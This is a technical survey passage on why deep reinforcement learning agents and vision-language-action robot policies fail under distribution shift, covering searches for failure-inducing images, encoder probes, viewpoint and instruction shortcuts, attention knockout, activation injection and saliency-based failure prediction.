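Testing one change at a time requires someone to think of the change. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal instead searched for images that produce a chosen response in the agent, such as a strong preference for braking (*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2019).

Changing pixels freely until the agent responds tends to produce meaningless patterns. The researchers therefore used 10,000 frames from the agent's own play to train a generator that turns a list of 100 numbers, $x$, into an image $g(x)$. The generator is trained to reconstruct the frames accurately, especially where a saliency map is bright, and to make the agent respond to each reconstruction as it did to the original. The saliency weighting keeps small but important objects from disappearing. In *Pong*, an agent that normally scored 14 points scored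 −8 when it played from an ordinary generator's images, which tended to leave out the ball. With the improved generator, it scored 14. In *Q\*bert*, however, the score fell from 64 to 31 even with the improved generator, so the images must have lacked something the agent needed.

The search then adjusts $x$ to minimise

$$E(x)=T\big(q(g(x))\big)+\alpha R(x)$$

where $q$ lists the agent's value estimates for each action, $T$ measures how far the response is from the desired one, and $R$ keeps $x$ close to the numbers that the generator trained with. To find situations that look bad whatever the agent does, they used

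$$T^-(q)=\frac{\sum_i q_i e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}$$

which is close to the highest value in $q$ when $\beta$ is large. Minimising it gives images in which even the best action has a low value.

This method raised the suspicion about the *Seaquest* agent's oxygen gauge. The researchers generated images that favoured each action in turn, and for every action, many of the images showed a nearly empty gauge, even though only going up makes sense when oxygen is that low.

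The researchers also trained an agent to drive in a simulated town where pedestrians crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. The images with low value estimates showed other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person. This suggested that the agent had not learned that pedestrians matter. To check this, the researchers put the agent in a town where pedestrians crossed while looking at their phones, and it ran them over.

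The check confirms the weakness, but the missing images could have a simpler cause. The generator also learned from the town with careful pedestrians, so it may have been unable to generate a person right in front of the car. If so, the images would look the same even for an agent that recognised the danger. Both explanations stem from the same gap in the training scenes, so the method was still useful for deciding what to test. For another driving agent, it produced empty roads among the images that favour braking, which showed that the agent braked needlessly.

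### Separating perception from control

Changing only the image, while keeping the physics and reward the same, helps show whether a failure comes from the encoder or the later layers. The right action stays the same, and the new image can affect the agent only through the encoder's output. If that output changes, the next step is to check whether the important information can still be decoded from it. Otherwise, the new image can't have caused a different action.

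Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues made this distinction on a large scale in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (2022), using both a simulated and a real robot. They trained 240 encoders and 11,520 policies for a robot finger with three joints, which had to reach a cube or push it to a target.

Each encoder reduced a camera image to ten numbers. The encoders were trained on simulated images with cubes in eight colours, then kept frozen while the policies were trained with only four of those colours. A cube in one of the other four colours is therefore new only to the policy, while a cube in a ninth colour is new to both the policy and the encoder.

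The table shows which properties predicted how well policies would reach the cube.

| Property | Colour new to the policy only | Colour new to the encoder too |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's reward in training | Predictive | Not predictive |
| How well the encoder's numbers reconstruct familiar images | Predictive | Not predictive |
| How accurately a small network reads the scene from them, familiar images | Predictive | Little use |
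| The same, on images with a similar shift | Predictive | Most predictive |
| Whether separate numbers describe separate properties (disentanglement) | No, after adjusting for accuracy | Not predictive |

The best predictor is essentially a probe, which Träuble and colleagues tested on images from shifted scenes. This took about a thousandth of the computation needed to train a reaching policy. It probably worked well because the probe and the policy both learn from the encoder's output in familiar scenes and then have to use it in unfamiliar ones. Most of the correlation came from the cube's position and orientation, which makes sense because the policy received the joint angles separately.

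Adding noise to the encoder's training images also helped when the scene was new to the encoder. Penalizing large weights in the policy's first layer improved results in both situations.

Many policies were still quite robust. When a sphere in a familiar colour replaced the cube, every policy came within 5 cm of it on average. The researchers also tested 50 reaching policies on a real robot with green and blue cubes, choosing policies whose encoders did well on the probe test with real images. About 80% of them brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube, without any training on the real robot or domain randomisation. A typical policy would probably do worse, because these were selected for their encoders.

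### How far the encoder's output drifts

How far the encoder's output moves is central to Lyu and colleagues' theory, but the direction also matters. In *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues measured both in a simple platform game. They kept the physics and reward fixed while they changed the background, added moving shapes that resembled the player's character, or altered the character's appearance.

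They first found the directions along which the encoder's 256 outputs vary most in training, using principal component analysis. The first ten accounted for more than 88% of the variance. They then computed how much of the shift in the average output lies along those directions:

$$E_\mu^{10}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10}(\Delta\mu_i)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{256}(\Delta\mu_i)^2}$$

Here $\Delta\mu_i$ is the change in the average along direction $i$. The result was between 85% and 96% for the three kinds of scene change. The new images mostly pushed the output to unusual values along familiar directions, which suggests that the later layers fail because they were never trained on such values.

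This comparison is flawed because the training outputs came from many moments of the game with one appearance, while the test outputs came from a single game state with many appearances. Even without any visual change, the average output for one state would differ from the average over many, probably along the same main directions. Comparing images of the same states before and after the change would avoid this problem. However, the researchers found a similar pattern in five Procgen games and in control tasks with real video in the background.

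Their remedy, *latent space perturbation*, gives the later layers practice with unusual values. During training it replaces the encoder's output $z$ with

$$\hat z=z+\sum_{i=1}^{q}p_i\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\varepsilon_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is one of the main directions, $\lambda_i$ the variance along it, $\varepsilon_i$ a random number from a standard normal distribution, and $p_i$ the strength of the noise. A strength of about 0.9, or nearly one standard deviation, worked best in the platform game.

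This raised the average return in changed scenes by up to 20%. It also beat ordinary PPO in all five Procgen games, although other methods did better in two. On a simulated task where a robot opens a door, the reward in changed scenes rose from about 13 to 20. The best strength and schedule differed between games, and a designer wouldn't know them in advance for a new game.

Adding equal noise in all 256 directions made agents perform worse, which Zelezetsky and colleagues take as evidence that the direction of the noise is what matters. But in most directions this noise was far larger than the normal variation, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of direction from the effect of amount.

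The method helps less when a new scene moves the output in unfamiliar directions. Inverting all the colours did this, as did changing the background, character and moving shapes together. Strong video backgrounds also did this to a frozen DINOv2 encoder (a successor to the DINO encoder in the driving tests), but much less to encoders trained on the task itself.

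## Robot policies that ignore the instruction or the scene

A vision-language-action model (VLA) also receives a written instruction, so it can fail in a way that a single-task robot arm cannot, by moving competently but carrying out the wrong task. Xing and colleagues told three VLAs, all trained on a large public collection of robot data, to put a spoon on a towel. All three tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection. Other VLAs respond to the instruction but reach for the place where the object used to be.

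### From a vision-language model to a robot policy

Developers build a VLA from a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on large numbers of images and texts. The VLM turns the image and the instruction into tokens, which are lists of numbers, and its layers pass information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. Some VLAs produce actions with the same network. Others, including π0, its successor π0.5 and the much smaller SmolVLA, pass the tokens to a second network, the *action expert*. In π0 and π0.5, the action expert uses flow matching, which turns random noise into a chunk of actions in small steps.

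A VLA usually learns by imitation in two rounds. It first trains on a broad collection of robot demonstrations, and developers then fine-tune it on the tasks they care about. Much of the research uses LIBERO, a benchmark with a simulated robot arm, four suites of ten tasks, and 50 demonstrations per task. Training and testing use the same tasks, objects and wording, so a policy can score above 95% without being able to handle any other combination.

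Fine-tuning can also damage what the VLM learned in pretraining. *Don't Blind Your VLA* reports that simple fine-tuning on actions degrades the visual representations. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the damage to the action expert, which typically starts with random weights. They argue that it quickly learns to predict actions from the image alone, and that its training signal then corrupts the VLM's representation of language.

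### How little an instruction can be worth

A demonstration may contain hundreds of images but only one instruction, which can often be inferred from the images. In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) derive how much a policy can lose by ignoring language in this situation.

Let $v$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. The conditional entropy $H(a\mid v)$ is the average uncertainty about the action that remains once the image is known. Imitation learning minimises the average of $-\log\pi(a\mid v,\ell)$, which cannot fall below $H(a\mid v,\ell)$. For a policy that receives only the image, the limit is $H(a\mid v)$. The difference between the two limits is the information that the instruction adds about the action:

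$$H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell)=I(a;\ell\mid v)=H(\ell\mid v)-H(\ell\mid v,a)\le H(\ell\mid v)$$

The second equality holds because mutual information is symmetric in the instruction and the action. The inequality holds because $H(\ell\mid v,a)$ cannot be negative. So if $H(\ell\mid v)\le\varepsilon$, the loss of the best vision-only policy is at most $\varepsilon$ higher than that of the best policy that also uses the instruction.

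Suppose that in a certain kitchen scene, 99% of the demonstrations have the instruction "open the drawer" and 1% have "close the drawer". Then

$$H(\ell\mid v)=-0.99\log_2 0.99-0.01\log_2 0.01\approx0.08\text{ bits}$$

If the two instructions were equally common, the figure would be 1 bit. A policy that always opens the drawer therefore loses very little in training, but it fails half the time in a test that uses both instructions equally often.

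The bound shows that a policy can lose little by ignoring language, but not that training will produce such a policy. Xu and colleagues add that the vision-only policy is simpler and so easier to learn. The bound is also loose when one scene is used for many tasks. In LIBERO's Goal suite, all ten tasks share a scene, so the first image leaves up to $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits of uncertainty about the instruction. In the other suites, the layout usually identifies the task.

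*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested several VLAs with a null prompt in place of the instruction. The table shows how often they still completed the task.

| Policy | Object suite, instruction | Object suite, null prompt | Goal suite, instruction | Goal suite, null prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
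| GR00T | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 91% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |

The bound suggests this pattern. On the Goal suite, 10% is about what a policy would score by picking one of the ten tasks at random. SmolVLA is an exception, since it failed all 500 episodes of the Object suite with a null prompt. But a null prompt is unlike anything in training, so a drop in success doesn't prove that a policy normally uses the meaning of its instructions. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 episodes.

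A policy can also learn to ignore the scene. If every demonstration of an instruction has the objects in the same places, the layout adds almost no information once the instruction is known, so the policy can memorize where the object was instead of finding it in the image.

### Swapping the camera views

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) directly tested the visual shortcut in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, using a design from Xing and colleagues. They split ten LIBERO tasks into two groups of five. During training, the camera filmed one group from angles between 10° and 25° and the other from between 55° and 70°. For the test, they swapped the views, filming the first group from 70° and the second from 10°. The policy had trained with both angles, so only the combination of task and view was new.

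The base policy completed 68% of tasks with the original pairing and none after the swap. It failed mostly by competently carrying out a task tied to the view instead of the one commanded, which it did at a rate of 0.73.

More training data did not fix this. Training the same policy on additional robot data with artificially varied viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds raised success with the original pairing to 82%, but after the swap success was 2% and the shortcut rate was still 0.69. The additional data varied the images but did not break the link between task and view in the LIBERO demonstrations.

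Their remedy first trains two encoders on video clips. One learns to give the same output when only the appearance of a clip changes, and the other learns to capture the appearance. The policy then learns to predict the first encoder's output for the near future, while a further training term keeps its representation of the present separate from the second encoder's output. Success after the swap rose to 58% and the shortcut rate fell to 0.05. The prediction step, which gives the method its name, doesn't seem to be what removes the shortcut. Without it, success after the swap was 62% and the shortcut rate was 0.03, although success with the original pairing fell from 66% to 50%.

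### Where the visual cue enters the network

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) used a smaller version of this test, with two tasks and one viewpoint for each, to find out why only some VLAs take the shortcut.

They first needed a measure of whether the network is heading for the instructed task or the one tied to the view. For each swapped example $x$, they averaged the action tokens' activations in the final layer, giving $h(x)$. They compared this with two reference points: $c_{\text{task}}$, the average for the training pair with the same instruction, and $c_{\text{cue}}$, the average for the pair with the same view. The *action margin* is

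$$m(x)=\frac{\lVert h(x)-c_{\text{task}}\rVert-\lVert h(x)-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

The margin is −1 if the activations match the instructed task exactly and 1 if they match the task tied to the view. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, higher margins went with higher shortcut rates (rank correlation 0.83).

*Attention knockout* then shows which sources move the margin. At one layer, it blocks the action tokens from attending to one source, such as the image or the instruction, and rescales the remaining attention to sum to one. If the margin falls, that source had been pushing the action towards the shortcut at that layer, and if it rises, the source had been correcting the action.

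In the three models shown (π0, SmolVLA and a variant of SmolVLA with an older VLM), the image pushed the action tokens towards the shortcut in early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction largely reversed this push in later layers. In the models prone to the shortcut, this correction was weak, or the later layers added to the push.

Knockout is an intervention, but its effect is measured as a distance between activations at the start of an episode, not as a movement of the arm. Blocking one layer at a time can also miss information that arrives through another layer as well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* warns more generally that tools designed for language models can produce plausible numbers on VLAs that no longer mean the same thing. This is less of a concern here because the margin closely matches the arm's behaviour.

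### Making the visual cue less convenient

The remedy from Gerigk and colleagues, *task scrubbing*, adds a small classifier during training to identify the task from the image tokens alone. The classifier learns normally, but its training signal is reversed before reaching the visual part of the network, so that part learns to make the classifier fail. The total loss is $L_{\text{action}}+w\,L_{\text{task}}$, where $w$ weights the second term.

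The table shows results without and with scrubbing on the two LIBERO tasks with the largest difference in viewpoint. The shortcut rate is the share of swapped-view episodes in which the arm went for the wrong bowl. SmolVLA-V1 uses the older VLM, and SmolVLA-VLM's action expert had no earlier training.

| Model | Shortcut rate | Success, swapped views | Success, training views |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |
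| SmolVLA-V1 | 45% → 0% | 4% → 64% | 37% → 66% |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 17% → 0% | 4% → 64% | 34% → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 100% → 0% | 0% → 26% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

In SmolVLA's first row, the policy never went for the wrong bowl but still failed 90% of the time, so avoiding the shortcut doesn't guarantee success. For π0.5, scrubbing worked with two of three random seeds, and the third kept a shortcut rate of about 90%. On a real robot, where the background and the colour of a cup had indicated which side to place it on, SmolVLA-V1's success rate when these cues were misleading rose from 0% to 100%.

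After training, a linear probe could still identify the task from the image tokens. Gerigk and colleagues think that scrubbing keeps changing the form of the visual information during training rather than removing it, so that the instruction becomes the steadier cue.

These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose $w$ for each model partly by its success with swapped views. They acknowledge there is no reliable way yet to choose it from ordinary training performance. They also tested only pairs of tasks. As an alternative to scrubbing, they penalised attention to the image directly. This raised *language share*, their measure of the instruction's influence on the action tokens, above 90% in every model tested. But π0 took the shortcut 68% of the time and π0.5 took it 79% of the time, so a high language share is poor evidence that the instruction controls the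 arm.

The swapped-view test is limited too, because the objects stay where they were in training, so a policy that recalls a fixed position for each instruction would pass. Scrubbing could encourage such recall, because it makes the policy rely more on language. Gerigk and colleagues didn't test their scrubbed policies on moved objects.

### When the instruction overrides the scene

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLAs on five LIBERO tasks, using two changes from the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, and recorded where the gripper first closed. The first change, *Position*, swaps the requested object with another one. Five of the six models almost always closed the gripper where the requested object used to be. The exception, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

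A policy that returns to the object's old place could be using either shortcut, because the scene and the instruction are both associated with that place. The second change, *Task*, distinguishes the shortcuts by keeping the scene the same and requesting a different object. Suppose the policy has always picked up soup in this scene and is now asked for butter. If it follows the scene, it goes to the soup. If it follows the instruction without looking, it goes to where the butter was in the butter's own training scene. It goes to the butter's current position only if it finds the butter in the image.

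OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA followed the scene. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the requested object had been, a behavior Zhang and colleagues call an instruction shortcut.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, found the same tendency by classifying what π0.5 did in 381 altered episodes. It repeated the original task's behaviour in 52% of episodes, carried out another task from training in 15%, followed the changed requirement at least approximately in 27%, and moved without a coherent plan in only 4%. These shares depend on which changes the researchers tested.

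In nine episodes, Chen and colleagues swapped two objects and also shifted them. Each time, the arm adjusted for the shift but grasped the wrong object, the one now in the requested object's old place. The arm therefore wasn't replaying a recorded path, but it used the instruction to select its general movement and vision only to refine it.

### Finding the object and reaching elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues tested whether π0.5 fails to find the moved object or finds it and goes elsewhere. They first measured how strongly the tokens for an object's name attended to each part of the image. In π0.5, this attention followed the object to its new place, where attention was 6.4 times the image average. In π0 and π0-FAST, attention to the object stayed near the average. The difference already existed before fine-tuning on LIBERO, so it comes from earlier training.

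They then blocked two routes from the instruction to the action. In the *grounding pathway*, image tokens attend to the instruction, and action tokens then attend to the image tokens. In the *direct pathway*, action tokens attend directly to the instruction. The counts below use a stricter definition of reaching the moved object, which excludes places the arm could have gone because of another training task.

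| π0.5, 200 episodes each | Moved object reached |
|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 29 |
| Grounding pathway blocked | 0 |
| Direct pathway blocked | 64 |

The policy therefore does use what it sees, but the direct pathway often sends the arm back to the old place. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct pathway blocked, so blocking it doesn't disrupt the policy in general. This resembles the maze network, whose channels tracked the cheese even though the mouse often went to the corner. But blocking the direct pathway still leaves 136 failures, so the instruction shortcut isn't the whole explanation. In π0, neither block led to any reaches, which fits its failure to find the object.

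The same two blocks can correct the policy without retraining. Let $v$ now be the velocity, the direction in which flow matching moves the noisy action at each step. If $v_g$ and $v_d$ are the changes in $v$ due to the grounding and direct pathways, the corrected velocity is

$$\tilde v=v+5v_g-v_d$$

On the Object suite with swapped positions, this raised π0.5's success from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. It didn't help with the barbecue sauce, because the method can only amplify an existing signal and the sauce's name drew little attention to the right object. Strengthening the whole instruction instead can make performance worse. With an earlier method that does this, π0.5 reached the alphabet soup in 5 of 50 episodes, down from 21, and mostly went to the butter that had taken the soup's place.

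### When each shortcut occurs

The two shortcuts depend on different correlations in the training data. A policy can rely on the scene alone if the scene or viewpoint identifies the task, and on the instruction alone if each instruction always comes with the same object positions. Ordinary LIBERO data mostly contains both correlations, so the model's design and earlier training influence which shortcut it learns. But the same model can learn either shortcut, depending on its training data. π0.5 followed the view in every swapped episode after training on two tasks with distinct viewpoints, but mostly follows the instruction after training on ordinary LIBERO.

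Xing and colleagues suggest that one reason is that networks tend to learn from the cue that varies most between parts of the dataset. A large change of viewpoint alters the whole image, while two instructions may differ by only a word or two. This hypothesis fits π0.5's behaviour, but nobody seems to have tested it by gradually varying both cues in a full-size VLA.

### Injecting one task into another

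Grant and colleagues describe a fine-tuned policy that puts alphabet soup into a basket. When the basket moves five centimetres to the left, the policy drops the soup off the table. They argue that such policies learn movements tied to absolute coordinates.

Their main evidence comes from replacing activations. They recorded the activations inside π0.5's action expert during one task, then injected them while the model was shown the scene of another. The arm followed the first task's trajectory in 99.6% of episodes. The rate was 99.8% for X-VLA and 96.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, but only 57% for GR00T and 52.1% for SmolVLA. These rates exclude episodes that were too close to call. With those included, the lowest rate among the first three models is 52.8%. Changing the activations randomly by the same amount had no more effect than chance.

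On a real robot arm, injection into the last two of the expert's 18 layers made π0.5 do the recorded task in all 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position, the arm still went to the recorded coordinates in all 50 trials, sometimes closing on nothing.

This shows that these layers control the movement, but it is weak evidence that the policy normally ignores the scene. The recorded activations came from a scene with the object in its old place, so they would probably contain the old position even if the policy tracked objects perfectly. Replaying a network's last layers should reproduce its output regardless of what the network has learned. Without injection, the arm went to the moved object. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in which they injected the VLM's output for another task. They acknowledge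 that this also replaces the policy's visual information. In 109 of 200 episodes, π0.5 ended nearer the other task's object, but it never completed that task.

The five-centimetre failure isn't typical of reaching either. In a test by Zhang and colleagues with objects moved less than 20 cm, π0.5 reached the object every time but completed the task in only 47.5% of episodes. Small shifts may cause more trouble after the grasp than before it.

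Inside a VLA, the VLM seems to encode the goal and the action expert the movement. In SmolVLA, injecting into the action expert sent the arm to the wrong place in 78.6% of episodes, compared with 25.6% for the VLM, where injection mostly made the arm stall. In four of five architectures, editing the VLM at the instruction-token positions restored the choice of task when no instruction was given.

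### Current scores on altered versions of LIBERO

The table shows success rates that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026. The last column comes from the Layout test in LIBERO-Plus, another altered version of the benchmark. That test varies where objects start. "Corrected" results use the altered velocity described above.

| Policy | Original LIBERO | Objects swapped | Different object or goal requested | LIBERO-Plus Layout |
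|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurboVLA | 97.7% | 5.8% | 8.7% | 73.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8% | 9.4% | 9.7% | 72.6% |
| SmolVLA | 87.3% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 60.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 7.5% | 24.7% | 76.9% |
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 31.7% | 29.6% | 85.8% |
| π0.5, corrected | 95.2% | 44.7% | 34.3% | 82.5% |

The model with the best original score is among the worst when objects are swapped. Scores on LIBERO-Plus Layout are much higher, presumably because the movement a model has learned often still nearly works after the layout changes.

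Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *APT* lists π0.5 at 0% or 1% in each suite when the instruction changes, far below the 29.6% here. Chen and colleagues corrected how LIBERO-PRO delivers instructions to the policy. A policy that never received the new instruction would score about zero, so the difference could be explained if *APT* used the uncorrected benchmark.

The choice of cameras also matters. When the external camera moves in LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT scores 10.4% in the comparison by Kim and colleagues, which excludes wrist-camera images, and 55.6% in the *APT* study. A wrist camera probably explains most of the difference, since its view doesn't change when the external camera moves. The best policies in the *APT* comparison average about 71% across all seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus.

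### Data diversity or architecture?

Gerigk and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning depends on more than the dataset, since models trained on identical demonstrations had shortcut rates from 0% to 100%. Size and general ability don't explain the differences. SmolVLA is much smaller than π0, and a variant built on the VLM with the highest benchmark scores did badly.

But many of these models also differ in their earlier training, which is a difference in data. The clearest case is SmolVLA-VLM, which has the same architecture as SmolVLA but an action expert that starts from random weights. In a second simulator, where the background colour indicated the task, its shortcut rate was 100%, while SmolVLA's was 0%. However, SmolVLA took the shortcut on the real robot in 27.5% of misleading episodes when both the cup and the background indicated the task. It also followed the scene in the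 tests by Zhang and colleagues.

Changing only the fine-tuning data can have just as large an effect. When Xing and colleagues added demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints, π0's shortcut rate fell from 0.6 to 0. On a real robot, Chen and colleagues compared policies trained on 400 demonstrations each. The policy whose demonstrations included the same instruction in layouts that required different movements succeeded in 35 of 40 trials at unseen positions, compared with 3 of 40 for the other policy. That policy also trained on matching layouts together, but in three simulation suites this added only 2 to 5 percentage points, and most of the gain came from the data.

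The amount of data matters much less than which correlations it breaks. π0.5 did at least 34 points worse on swapped objects and changed requests than on the original tasks when trained on anywhere from a quarter to all of the original LIBERO demonstrations. In an experiment by Xing and colleagues, each task had its own viewpoint, so increasing the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 reduced MiniVLA's success in new combinations of task and viewpoint to zero. New layouts must also look different to the policy. When Chen and colleagues mirrored scenes front to back, the main objects stayed in similar parts of the image, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

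Whether the data separates the cues therefore seems to matter more than architecture, at least for correlations the developer knows about. But the model's design and earlier training affect how easily it learns a shortcut when the fine-tuning data allows one. No study has varied architecture, earlier training and fine-tuning data independently, so their separate contributions are unknown.

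## Predicting robot failures from attribution maps and internal activations

Researchers usually explain a robot's failure after it happens. Explanations would be more useful if they could also be used to predict failures, either by identifying before deployment which tasks a robot will do badly or by detecting trouble during an episode while someone can still step in.

### Scoring the influence of the background

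Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, measure how much a VLA's actions depend on parts of the image that shouldn't matter. (This is a separate study from *Seeing Is Not Reaching*.) Their *Interventional Significance Score* (ISS) is a form of perturbation saliency. It lays a 7-by-7 grid over the camera images, blurs a random selection of cells, runs the policy and records how far the predicted action moves. After $N$ runs, the score of region $i$ is

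$$S_i=\frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-m_{i,k})\,\lVert \pi(V_k)-\pi(V)\rVert^2$$

where $V$ is the original set of images, $V_k$ is the partly blurred set in run $k$, and $m_{i,k}$ is 1 if that run left the region sharp and 0 if it blurred it. Since $p$ is the probability of leaving a region sharp, $N(1-p)$ is the number of runs expected to blur it. The score is therefore roughly the average squared change in the action when the region is blurred.

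Suppose there are three regions (a cup, the gripper and a wall), four runs, and $p=0.5$. The squared change in the action is 0.09 when the cup and wall are blurred together, 0.12 for the cup and gripper, 0.04 for the gripper alone and 0.01 for the wall alone. The cup scores $(0.09+0.12)/2=0.105$, the gripper 0.08 and the wall 0.05. The order is sensible, but the wall's score is five times its effect alone because one of its two runs also blurred the cup. More runs wouldn't fix this, so only the ranking of regions is meaningful.

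The *Nuisance Mass Ratio* (NMR) turns the map into one number. If $H_k$ is the set of pixels in the top $k$% of scores and $\Omega$ is the part of the image that is irrelevant to the task, then

$$\mathrm{NMR}_k=\frac{|H_k\cap\Omega|}{|H_k|}$$

In an image of 1,000 pixels, the top 10% is 100 pixels. If 30 of them lie on the background, the ratio is 0.3.

Makowski and colleagues used ISS on navigation models, where they also perturbed the instruction by deleting words or replacing them with antonyms.

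### Does the ratio predict success?

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 3,600 demonstrations of 18 simulated tasks. They tested it on those tasks in new scenes and on 23 new tasks, with 25 trials per task for each of five random seeds. It succeeded in 59% of trials on the training tasks, 29% on the 13 new tasks that resembled them, and 17% on the 10 that did not.

Across all 41 tasks, the correlation between success and the ratio for the top 10% of pixels was −0.77, so a straight-line fit explains about 59% of the variation in success. This is strong, but it comes from the best of five cut-offs the researchers tried, and it mixes familiar and unseen tasks. If the ratio were simply higher on unseen tasks, it would correlate with success even if it didn't separate the unseen tasks the policy can do from those it can't. Zhang and colleagues don't report the correlation for the 23 unseen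 tasks alone, the figure that matters most for prediction.

The effective sample is also smaller than the 205 data points, one for each combination of task and seed, because 13 of the 18 familiar tasks had exactly the same success rate with every seed. It is closer to 41 observations. Each data point is an average over 25 trials, so the correlation gives no information about which trials will fail.

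The background's share of the image might predict failure as well as the ratio does. A random heatmap would have a ratio equal to that share. Tasks with small objects have more background and may also be harder, which could produce a negative correlation even if the policy never used the background. Comparing the ratio with the background's share of each image would test this.

The researchers compared ISS with two ways of scoring regions that need less computation, attention and the size of the image tokens' activations. They disturbed the irrelevant regions in 1,000 episodes and checked whether the map changed more when the action changed more. For three kinds of disturbance, the correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for ISS; 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention; and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.40 for activation size. ISS has an advantage in this test because its scores are themselves changes in the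 action, and one of the disturbances used the same kind of random blurring as ISS. The researchers did not compare how well the three methods predict success.

### What the ratio can miss

People decide which regions are irrelevant. In this study, the simulator labelled the arm, the objects and their supports exactly, and the study treated everything else, including shadows, as irrelevant. But a shadow can show how high the gripper is above the table, so a policy may have good reason to use it. On a real robot, another model would have to find the regions, and its mistakes would affect the ratio.

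A low ratio doesn't rule out a shortcut either. A policy that reaches for an object's old position may depend on the instruction and the sight of its own arm, neither of which counts as nuisance. The ratio also doesn't measure how much the image affects the action overall. Even if blurring any part of the image hardly changes the action, some pixels still make up the top 10%.

A high ratio doesn't always mean failure. π0.5 succeeded in 87% of trials at closing a jar, yet in one example from that task, with various disturbances added to the image, the ratio was between 0.21 and 0.56 for the two fixed cameras. It was at most 0.15 for the wrist camera, which probably sees less background, so part of this difference may come from the view and not the policy.

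Blurred images are unfamiliar to the policy. Most perturbation methods have this problem, but it may be worse here. Zhang and colleagues chose $p=0.3$, which blurs about 70% of each image if $p$ is the probability of leaving a region sharp, or 30% if $p$ is the masking ratio, as they also call it. With these settings, masking changed the action about six times as much on unseen tasks as on familiar ones. The policy may be reacting to the blur itself, especially on unseen tasks, where predicting failure would be most useful.

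The squared change in the action is also a poor measure when several actions would work. If a robot can go round an obstacle on either side, a harmless blur might switch it from left to right and produce a huge score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also that ISS is too slow to use during an episode, since 100 masks take 5.2 seconds per time step, 66 times as long as running the policy once.

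### Two Octo models, two diagnoses

In *Beyond performance*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2025) made saliency maps to explain an unexpected failure. They ran both versions of Octo, a robot policy trained on a large collection of real demonstrations, on a simulated industrial arm. Octo-small and Octo-base were given simple tasks, such as touching or hovering above the object of a given colour or shape. Coming within 6 cm counted as success.

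Neither version could do any of the tasks. Changing the camera angle, the background or the way the simulator interpreted Octo's actions didn't help. The researchers didn't test Octo on the same tasks with a real arm, so we don't know how far its performance fell.

They next froze Octo and used reinforcement learning to train a new action network on its output. About 50 set-ups failed. The best run peaked at a success rate of about 25%, mostly through lucky object positions and movements that ignored the images. As a check, they gave the action network the target's true relative position instead of Octo's output, and it reached 100% success after 80,000 steps. This makes a faulty simulator or reward function unlikely, but it doesn't show that the original problem was equally easy to learn, because the check used only one target and required no instruction.

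To find out what had gone wrong, they adapted Grad-CAM, which normally explains an image classifier. If $A^k$ is channel $k$ of the last convolutional layer and $y$ is the score for a class, Grad-CAM computes

$$\alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad \text{map}=\max\Big(0,\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big)$$

where $Z$ is the number of positions in the channel. Octo has no class score, so the researchers replaced $y$ with the sum of all the numbers in its readout tokens, which the transformer passes to the action network. They left out the action network itself because they had no working one for the simulator. They also made maps with every $\alpha_k$ set to 1 to see what the convolutional layers respond to on their own.

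Kube and colleagues concluded from the maps that Octo-base fails because of a vision problem and Octo-small because of a language problem. On familiar real images, Octo-base's maps highlighted the relevant objects and shifted when the instruction changed. In simulation, they mostly highlighted irrelevant areas, even in the convolutional layers. Octo-small's maps highlighted the objects and gripper well in simulation but stayed the same when the instruction changed.

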